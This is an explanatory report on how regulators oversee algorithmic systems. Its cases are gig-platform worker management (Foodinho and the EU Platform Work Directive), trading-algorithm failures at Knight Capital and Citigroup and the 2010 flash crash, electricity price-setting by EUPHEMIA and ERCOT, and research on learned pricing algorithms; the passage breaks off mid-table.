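The third part counted only for riders who chose at least five high-demand shifts in seven days. A rider who looks after children in the evenings and can work only four such shifts would apparently score at most 65 out of 100, even with perfect marks for everything else. She would then get a worse choice of shifts, which could also lower her productivity score. Her records would show fewer good shifts, but she would have needed a great deal of guessing to work out the threshold of five from them.

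In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* reports breaches of the rules on transparency, security and privacy by design. It also reports a breach of Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. The authority ordered Foodinho to change how it handled riders' data and to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). Foodinho therefore had to run a statistical test on its own algorithms, the one that outside researchers would most have liked to run.

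The second case began after newspapers reported that Foodinho had disconnected the account of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who died after a road accident in Florence in October 2022. The order, Garante (2024), lists six days of inspections at the company's registered office between December 2022 and July 2023. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the authority found Foodinho sending riders' personal data, including their location, to other companies without telling the riders. Foodinho sent the data even when a rider wasn't working and, until August 2023, even when the app wasn't active. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this from pay records or the riders' screens.

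The authority also found that Foodinho still lacked safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention and the right to contest, even though it had been fined for the same failure in 2021. The new order required trained staff to check the algorithm's decisions, clearer messages to riders whose accounts were blocked or deactivated, and an icon to show when location tracking was on. Access to internal records gave the authority much better evidence than workers could gather, but the first fine did not make Foodinho comply. An order of this kind needs a follow-up inspection, preferably before a death prompts one.

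### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give workers some of this information without an investigation. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) summarises the main duties. Platforms must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and may not let an algorithm fire anyone. They may not track off-duty workers, which Foodinho did. They must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can contest decisions affecting their working conditions and get a person to review significant ones. Such a review could become a formality, as Green found with human oversight in government.

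*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also lets workers' representatives bring in an expert of their choice when they need one to examine a proposed system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. In the Uber audit, each driver's data arrived as 40 to 45 disorganized files, and the researchers spent two years working with drivers and organisers. An expert with a right to be consulted could have questioned dynamic pricing before it started. The Directive doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, and how much an expert can learn elsewhere will depend on the data that national law lets her see.

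Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the Directive, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

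Eight countries had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch. Germany was one of them, and Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that the German upper house had asked the government for a bill in September. The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law contains its rules. In the meantime, a delivery rider in Berlin can use the GDPR to ask for a copy of her data, as the Uber drivers did under the equivalent British law.

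## How are trading algorithms supervised when they act faster than people?

A trading algorithm can lose a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Later records can explain the loss but not prevent it, so regulators rely heavily on automatic limits that take effect without anyone's approval. Official investigations of three failures describe where such limits worked and where they were missing. At two of the firms involved, Knight Capital and Citigroup, staff also received warnings in time but did not act on them.

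All three cases involved conventional programs written by people, not learned policies or language-model agents. Each program carried out a "parent" order by sending one or more "child" orders to the market. Traders split large orders so that a big sale doesn't push the price down at once. Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, but not if it only decides where to send the order. Trading that meets this definition is still algorithmic if a person approves every order, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

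### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, share prices suddenly fell and then recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces this to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce.

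The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had traded in that minute, it would try to sell about 900. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had arrived. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that sellers can find buyers.

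Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the E-mini fell by more than 5%. The exchange's software then paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and some changed hands for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. Exchanges cancelled only those trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, more than 20,000 in all, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss.

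The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary report on 18 May and the final one on 30 September. The full reconstruction of a market fall that lasted a few minutes therefore took 147 days.

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, disputed the result almost immediately. It said that the firm's sales made up less than 9% of E-mini volume while they lasted, and that more than half of them took place as prices were rising again. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with prices in other markets. Without it, buyers elsewhere did less to absorb the sales.

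In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had contributed to the Flash Crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) found it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and considered the regulators' account consistent with the data.

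The regulators' explanation, a large sale in a thin market, has therefore held up fairly well, though it may be incomplete. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had already said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The exchange's pause didn't depend on knowing the cause. Prices reversed direction immediately afterwards, although a single episode can't prove that the pause was responsible.

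### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million because a technician failed to copy new code to one computer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
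| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checks the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending e-mails that mention "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending child orders without stopping |
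| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. It worked correctly on seven servers, but on the eighth the setting turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

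The system sent 97 of the e-mails before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that type. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen displayed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when volume was high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a position came from.

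Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to make the same error.

Comparing the total of the completed child orders with the size of the customer's order would have caught the problem. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the child orders that Knight has completed should never add up to more than 1,000. Another part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router, the program that sent out the child orders. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control needs no information about how the router chooses its orders, just as an auditor can check that an operating theatre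 plan fits into 24 hours without following how the solver produced it.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they met the SEC's new market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

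### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order totaled about $444 billion.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the screen didn't reveal the mistake. The trader checked a figure that should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the figure came out as −58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, although other fields showed the true value.

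At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. A trader can override soft blocks, which produced most of the warnings, but not hard blocks, which produced the rest. The most useful warning, about the total size of the order, showed no amount because the price was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. Another box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

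| What happened to the order | Individual share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The selling algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It spread the sales over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume, which gave the trader time to notice the error. An accurate explanation of its timing would not have exposed it, because the error was in the order the algorithm received. At 9:07 the trader saw an unexpected position on another screen and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about $100 million a minute. An index of European shares outside the UK had dropped to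 just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. Its replacements received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't escalate them. They were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other desks and checking news services to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the replacements 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

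Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of an order, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that having one would have prevented the whole incident. A separate control suspended trading in a share when its price moved past a set limit. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and never reviewed it.

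According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Citigroup's internal auditors had already reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this order system. The auditors warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. Three months later, a trader closed the same kind of warning box, although the warning was valid, and said that traders saw it frequently because of data problems. In May 2021, a software bug disabled a check for duplicate orders, and Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million child orders for one client.

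The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018. It accepts that the firm fixed a large majority of the issues its internal reviewers had raised, but some important gaps remained. The two regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million or so. Auditing evidently can't protect a market if a firm takes too long to act on the findings.

### Eight layers of supervision

Regulators combine several controls because they don't expect any one to catch everything. Most of these controls don't require anyone to understand why an algorithm chose a particular trade.

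| Layer | What it does | Do people need to know the algorithm's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists each algorithm with its purpose, owner and limits | No, only its purpose |
| Testing | Runs the algorithm in simulated markets | No, but they need to know how it should behave |
| Phased release | Begins with small trades in the real market | No, but they need to know how it should behave |
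| Pre-trade controls | Block orders that exceed set limits | No |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | No |
| Exchange halt | Pauses trading after a large price move | No |
| Surveillance | Searches for signs of market abuse | Sometimes, to tell abuse from legitimate trading |
| Reconstruction | Works out what happened afterwards | Often |

The main EU law on algorithmic trading is a directive called MiFID II, with the details set out in technical standards called RTS 6. Firms must test their algorithms, monitor them in real time and assess their own compliance every year. The UK kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU.

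Before an algorithm trades, the firm should list it in an inventory so that supervisors know which program to investigate and who can stop it. Knight's written description of its systems omitted important trading desks for months, and staff had to correct it before they could evaluate the controls. Firms should also test the connections between systems. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it didn't examine how a mistaken order would pass from the order screen to the algorithm and on to an exchange. A better test would have entered a huge order in a test copy of these systems with the price feed switched off.

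Phased release works only if somebody checks each phase. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange programme that would use it didn't start until 1 August, so the stages couldn't show how the code would handle the programme's real orders.

RTS 6 requires pre-trade limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy without a person's approval. ESMA expects each limit to be a hard block, which a trader can't override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller ones. Soft blocks, which a trader can override, are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests requiring traders to re-enter the order's details to get past one. A trader who had to type "196 billion" would be more likely to notice a mistake than one who could click "OK".

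Limiting the size of each child order, one of the smaller orders into which an algorithm splits a parent order, does not limit the total. If the limit is 200 shares per order, an algorithm can send orders for 100 shares all day without breaking it. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order as well, and to compare it with the running total of the child orders. Knight lacked that comparison, and Citigroup's London desk lacked a limit on the parent order.

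Pre-trade controls can't stop a bad trade that is within the limits people set. Limits that are too tight block legitimate orders when markets are volatile, which is why Citigroup loosened one of its own in 2020. ESMA asks firms to justify their limits with data, review them regularly and count how often each one blocks an order.

A kill switch is useful only if somebody uses it soon enough. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router long before they understood the fault, but they had no rule requiring them to. Such a rule can be as simple as disconnecting any system whose trades exceed its customers' orders. However, stopping a system leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken and may interrupt trades that were reducing a risk.

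An exchange halt gives everyone time to react, including firms that did nothing wrong. In June 2010 US regulators began a trial of automatic pauses for single shares, and in September a trial of new rules for cancelling trades, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. US exchanges have since replaced the single-share pauses with a system that blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. If the index falls 20%, trading stops until the next day.

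Trading halts are triggered by price moves, so they do little about an error that is expensive for one firm but moves prices only slightly. They also have to cover related markets. In 2010, for example, a pause in E-mini futures trading didn't stop trading in individual shares.

Firms and exchanges search completed trades and cancelled orders for signs of manipulation. The reason for a cancellation matters because a trader may cancel an order either to mislead others or because the price has changed. In US law, spoofing requires an intention to cancel the order before it is executed. EU law also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. That test would be easier to apply to a learned policy, which has no written purpose for each order. Collusion between learning algorithms is harder to detect by searching trades and orders, because each algorithm's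 orders may look ordinary.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and firms. Two years later the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for US shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it, through every change and transfer, until it trades or is cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They must record times to the millisecond or better and generally submit the data by the next morning.

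With such records, investigators could have matched Knight's 212 customer orders to its 4 million trades within days. The trail would have been less helpful for the flash crash because it doesn't include futures, so it would have shown the fall in individual shares but not the 75,000 E-mini futures. It records orders and trades but not what people saw on their screens or which e-mails they ignored, so investigators still need the firm's own audit trail for those.

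The database was operating at the start of 2026, but its cost and scope were in dispute. Critics have long objected that it collects data on millions of investors who are not suspected of wrongdoing. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. Investigators can still link one person's trades through a code, but they have to ask a broker who the person is. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the cost, and the SEC began a wider review of the system that year.

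### What the FCA found at ten firms

The three failures show little about how well firms normally control their algorithms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) provides broader evidence, but it covers only ten firms, of different sizes, that trade with their own money. The FCA read the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings about areas that needed more attention.

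All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many had placed them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Some inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour and limits, though some didn't name the people allowed to operate it. Firms generally released algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

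The weaknesses were mostly in people's knowledge and in testing. Compliance staff, who check that a firm obeys the rules, must have at least a general understanding of its algorithms. At some firms they knew too little to challenge the trading effectively, and some also had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls. Some simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some didn't understand well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms. At some firms, a few people had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse.

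The finding on pre-trade controls is encouraging, but the FCA doesn't report sending mistaken orders through the firms' systems to see whether the controls stopped them. Knight's own review had also found that its existing controls worked. A test with deliberate errors would be stronger evidence, and the testers wouldn't need to understand the trading strategy.

Compliance officers need to understand a firm's controls more than they need to understand its algorithms' strategies. An officer who understands the controls can ask what the largest possible order is and who can change that limit, even without following the strategy. Asked about the follow-up, the FCA disclosed in its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has made or will make improvements. By September 2025,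 a month after publishing the review, it had made no further data requests.

### ESMA's briefing on changes, suppliers and AI

ESMA's 2026 briefing resulted from a review that ESMA and national regulators began after Citigroup's mistaken order. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance for supervisors (ESMA, 2026).

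Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Examples include a new market, a new data supplier, a different limit, or retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must also approve each change and record it with the time it was made.

Small changes can add up to a material one. Suppose a firm raises an algorithm's typical order size by 2% a week and regards each increase as too minor to test. After a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A reviewer should therefore compare the current version with the last one the firm fully tested, not only with last week's.

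ESMA also explains the required stress test, in which a firm's systems must handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This is fairly easy to test for messages but harder for complete trades, from the creation of an order to the paperwork afterwards, so for trades ESMA asks for reasonable assurance. Because the test measures only capacity, it could have exposed Knight's slow monitoring screen but not the missing code on its eighth server, which handled an enormous volume without difficulty.

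A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The firm needs access to the supplier's test records and must be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. It must also help set the pre-trade limits, because the supplier doesn't know how much the firm can afford to lose. These expectations are directly relevant to the firms in the FCA's review that relied on their suppliers' testing.

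The briefing's guidance on AI mostly applies existing rules. MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI specifically, so ESMA recommends that firms cover it in their annual self-assessments. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out algorithmic trading, but the list is subject to annual review. The Act's transparency duties may apply if a trading system interacts directly with people.

ESMA describes a common arrangement in which a learned model or generative AI predicts what to trade, and a conventional algorithm turns the prediction into orders, often with no person in between. It asks firms to consider the full range of predictions when they set pre-trade limits, including whether the same inputs can produce different predictions. Such limits are a practical way to supervise a model that nobody can read, because they hold whatever the model predicts. For example, a firm might cap each order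 at $1 million and its total position at $20 million. It can still lose a lot of money within those caps if the predictions are bad.

ESMA goes further and says that algorithms "should be explainable". It derives this from the rule that compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and adds that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the decisions. It doesn't specify how detailed or accurate the explanation must be. A description of the model's purpose, data and typical behaviour might satisfy the rule on general understanding, but it wouldn't explain why the model sold a particular share at 10:03. Explanations of individual trades would be most useful in an abuse investigation. They would have done little for Knight or Citigroup, which needed to stop the orders first.

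## How are systems that set market prices checked?

Trading halts and pre-trade controls limit the damage from a bad order, but they can't show whether a market's prices are right. How well anyone can check prices depends largely on what sets them. In wholesale electricity, one optimizer sets prices for the whole market under published rules, and an outsider with the archived inputs can recalculate the prices. When each firm has its own pricing algorithm that learns from experience, there are no written pricing rules to reapply, so an auditor has to work out from the firms' behaviour whether they are competing.

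### From bids to prices in Europe

An algorithm called EUPHEMIA sets the prices at which much of Europe trades electricity for the following day. The *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (PCR PXs, 2024), from the eight power exchanges behind the algorithm, explains how it works. Buyers and sellers send orders to their local exchange, and grid operators supply the limits on how much power the network can carry. EUPHEMIA then calculates which orders to accept, and at what prices, to maximize total economic surplus. This is the sum of buyers' gains from paying less than they offered, sellers' gains from receiving more than they asked, and congestion rent.

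Congestion rent arises when a full power line causes prices to differ between the zones it connects. Suppose power stations in a northern zone can produce 600 MWh in an hour at €20 per MWh, and northern customers need 200 MWh. Southern customers need 300 MWh, and southern power stations charge €60 per MWh. If the line between the zones can carry only 200 MWh, the south has to produce the remaining 100 MWh itself. The price is then €20 in the north and €60 in the south, and the congestion rent on the 200 MWh crossing the line is 200 × €40 = €8,000. If the line could carry 300 MWh, the price would be €20 in both zones.

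Within a zone, the price determines which ordinary orders go through. The Czech market operator OTE sets out the rule in its slides on EUPHEMIA. The algorithm fully accepts an offer to sell below the market price and rejects one above it. Some sellers offer more power as the price rises, and for these the accepted share is

accepted share = (market price − lowest price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price)

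A power station that offers its first unit at €30 and its last at €50 would sell three quarters of its output at a market price of €45.

### A profitable bid that loses

Some power stations can't run at three quarters of their capacity, or can't start up for a single hour. Their owners can submit a block order, which EUPHEMIA has to accept in full or reject. This rule can produce a result that looks like a mistake. Suppose buyers need 100 MWh and would pay almost anything for it, and there are three sellers.

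| | Reject B | Accept B |
|---|---|---|
| A sells up to 90 MWh at €20 | 90 MWh | 70 MWh |
| B sells exactly 30 MWh at €40, or nothing | 0 | 30 MWh |
| C sells up to 50 MWh at €90 | 10 MWh | 0 |
| Total cost at the sellers' asking prices | €2,700 | €2,600 |
| Market price | €90 | €20 |
| B's profit | €0 | −€600 |

Accepting B is €100 cheaper overall, but no single price allows it. If B is accepted, A sells only part of its offer, so the price has to be A's own €20. At any higher price, EUPHEMIA would have to accept all 90 MWh from A, and there would be too much power. At €20, B would lose €20 on each of its 30 MWh, and EUPHEMIA may not accept a block at a loss, according to the summary of the Nord Pool exchange's rulebook in Flex Wiki's *Source*. It therefore rejects B, and the price rises to €90.

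B's owner then sees that its €40 offer was rejected even though the market price was €90. The industry calls such an offer a paradoxically rejected block. The price is €90 only because B was rejected, so B could not have sold at that price. A contrastive explanation would show the owner the €600 loss that accepting B would have caused.

*SDAC's move to 15-minute market time units*, by N-SIDE, the company that develops EUPHEMIA, says that some of these rejections are unavoidable because no method can respect price caps, keep payments in balance and avoid every paradoxical acceptance and rejection. Europe planned to replace hourly prices with 15-minute ones from the trading day of 30 September 2025, according to HUPX's *Market Coupling Steering Committee Aligns on Revised Go-Live Date for 15-Minute MTU* (2025). The problem now affects some ordinary orders too, because an hourly order in a market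 with 15-minute prices ties four periods together and so behaves rather like a block.

As with an operating theatre plan, it is easier for an auditor who has the orders, prices and power flows to check that EUPHEMIA followed these rules than to check that it found the best set of orders to accept. EUPHEMIA looks for a good first solution and then tries to improve it until time runs out. N-SIDE reports that the exchanges raised the time limit from 17 to 30 minutes for the change to 15-minute prices. Without a certificate or a proven limit on how far the result is from the best one, an outsider can't tell how much surplus a longer run would have added.

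Rerunning the algorithm on the same inputs may not give exactly the same result. Its public description lists several causes, including running on several processors at once, and gives remedies. European rules require the exchanges to publish this description and update it with every new version, so an auditor at least knows which version of the algorithm's rules was in force on the day.

### Texas orders the price to the cap

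The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs a similar optimizer every five minutes. It coordinates more than 710 generating resources, according to Potomac Economics' *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022). In February 2021, a winter storm froze almost half the state's generating equipment. The Supreme Court of Texas describes what followed in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024).

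Early on 15 February, the grid came within five minutes of total collapse, and ERCOT ordered blackouts to save it. The price should have been close to its legal maximum of $9,000 per MWh, because the market's designers wanted high prices during shortages to attract every available generator. Instead, it fell at times to about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and believed these reserves caused its pricing formula to calculate prices as if the blackouts had ended.

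That evening the state's Public Utility Commission ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts. ERCOT's staff did this without rewriting the software. Part of the formula recalculates the price as if emergency measures had not reduced demand, and at 22:15 staff entered 19,000 MW in a field that feeds this step. Demand in the recalculation then exceeded supply, which pushed the price to the cap.

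ERCOT kept the price there until 9:00 on 19 February, although it had recalled the last blackout order at 23:55 on the 17th. The override is easy to find in the records because the field had been zero earlier in the month. The field stayed at 20,000 MW from 20:45 on the 17th, while the actual blackouts fell to zero.

### Sixteen billion dollars, or five

Texas pays an independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, to review ERCOT's markets. The monitor accepted high prices during the blackouts but objected to them in the 33 hours afterwards. In a letter of 11 March, Potomac Economics (2021) estimated that ERCOT had overpriced energy by $16 billion in those hours, and that correcting the errors the monitor listed would move $5.1 billion between companies.

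| Correction | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Energy that companies bought or sold in real time | $3.2 billion |
| Payments to generators for power that they would have liked to sell at $9,000 but that ERCOT did not need | $1.0 billion |
| Reserves priced above $9,000 | $0.9 billion |

The gross and net totals measure different things. Suppose a city's utility uses 100 MWh, generates 90 of them itself and buys 10. If the price is $8,000 per MWh too high, the power it uses is overpriced by $800,000, but the city overpays only $80,000. The gross total adds up the first figure for every company, and the net total adds up the second. The monitor kept its gross figure of $16 billion and added a net figure of $3.2 billion, although Watson (2021), reporting for S&P Global, wrote that it had lowered its estimate of the erroneous charges from one to the other. Five days later the monitor was using $4.2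 billion, the sum of the first two rows of the table.

The two smaller charges may have done the most harm. Many companies had protected themselves against high energy prices with contracts or their own power stations, but these charges were difficult or impossible to insure against. Potomac Economics thought they could ruin a company that had prepared properly, and it asked the commission to correct at least those two.

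Officials disputed that there had been an error. Arthur D'Andrea, the commission's chairman, told legislators that large factories had agreed to stay offline and that lower prices might have brought them back too soon, causing new blackouts. Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, called the decision "a judgment call". Carrie Bivens, who led the monitor's work in Texas, replied that ERCOT had plenty of reserves for most of the period, as Watson (2021) reported after a later hearing. She also said factories regularly decide for themselves whether to run.

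D'Andrea also objected to changing prices after the event. S&P Global quotes him as warning that a correction meant to protect consumers might bankrupt a cooperative or a city. Some public utilities had prepared well and sold power at the high price, and futures contracts based on the old prices had already paid out. The Texas Senate voted 27 to 3 to order new prices, but the House did not pass the bill.

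### Recalculating the price from the archive

The monitor's estimate does not cover the prices the software would have set if the commission had never intervened. London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) estimates those prices for the whole period of the override. Vistra, whose subsidiary Luminant was suing over the orders, paid for the study.

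For each of the 1,088 runs, the consultants rebuilt the sellers' offers and found how much power the optimizer had bought. They then set the overridden field back to zero, added any genuine emergency measures to demand, and used the offers to find the new price.

| February 2021 | Actual average, per MWh | Recalculated average, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 15th, from 22:15 | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16th | $9,000 | $4,194 |
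| 17th | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18th | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19th, until 9:00 | $8,840 | $965 |
| Whole period | $8,982 | $2,404 |

To test their method, they also recalculated prices for the hours just before the override and came within 1% on average, which is good evidence that they understood the formula. They could do all this because ERCOT publishes most of the formula's inputs.

| Archived input | Use in the recalculation |
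|---|---|
| Each seller's prices and quantities, published after 60 days | Rebuilding the supply available to each run |
| Combined offers, published after two days | Checking the rebuilt supply |
| Components of the price and emergency measures, run by run | Finding the override and removing it |
| Probabilities of running short, by season and time of day | Recalculating the extra payment for reserves |
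| The market's rules as they stood in January 2021 | Applying the right formula |

Texas law requires ERCOT to publish part of this archive, the prices and quantities that sellers offer, under a rule reproduced by Justia. But an archive can contain errors. ERCOT's *M-B040326-01 60-Day SCED Disclosure Report* (2026) states that one of its published files had turned blanks into zeros for two months of offers to provide reserves. A blank presumably means that a seller made no offer in that price field, while a zero looks like an offer to provide reserves for free, so an auditor who trusted the file could have calculated prices that were far too low. ERCOT posted corrected files a week later.

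The recalculation also assumes that sellers and customers would have behaved the same way at lower prices, which D'Andrea disputed. If factories had restarted on 18 February, demand would have been higher and the price might have been well above $758. The study is convincing about what the formula would have produced from the recorded offers, but it can't settle whether the formula gave a sensible price during a blackout. The commission had intervened because it thought the formula did not.

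### What the courts decided

Luminant, which both buys and sells power, said it had lost a net $1 billion by buying at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. In March 2023, the Texas Court of Appeals ruled in its favor in *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas*. The court held that the commission had exceeded its powers, since Texas law prefers competition to regulation in setting electricity prices.

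On 14 June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision. It held that the law also gives the commission complete authority over ERCOT to keep the grid reliable, and that the preference for competition sometimes has to yield. The court also found that the commission had substantially followed the procedure for emergency rules.

The judges declined to consider whether the price increase was necessary or whether the blackouts alone had saved the grid, saying that such decisions belong to the commission. They found the orders lawful without endorsing the $9,000 price as correct. They did accept that ERCOT's rules allow it to reprice a whole market afterwards, and noted that ERCOT had done so shortly before the storm. A recalculation can therefore have practical consequences, but only if someone with legal authority decides that the original price was wrong.

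### Pricing algorithms that learn

A seller whose algorithm learned its own way of pricing has no archive of rules. The main worry is that several such algorithms could learn to keep prices high together without being told to and without exchanging messages. To treat this as illegal collusion, competition law usually requires some kind of agreement or concerted conduct, which may be missing here.

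Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this can happen in a simulated market. Two sellers chose among 15 prices in each period, knowing only the prices of the period before. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable every price seems in every situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices, the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm updates one of them:

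new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more. These random picks become less frequent over time.

Each unit costs 1 to make, and sales change smoothly with price. Each seller's sales are xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ) ÷ 0.25) and pᵢ is that seller's price. This formula and the unit cost determine what each seller earns in a single period.

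| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
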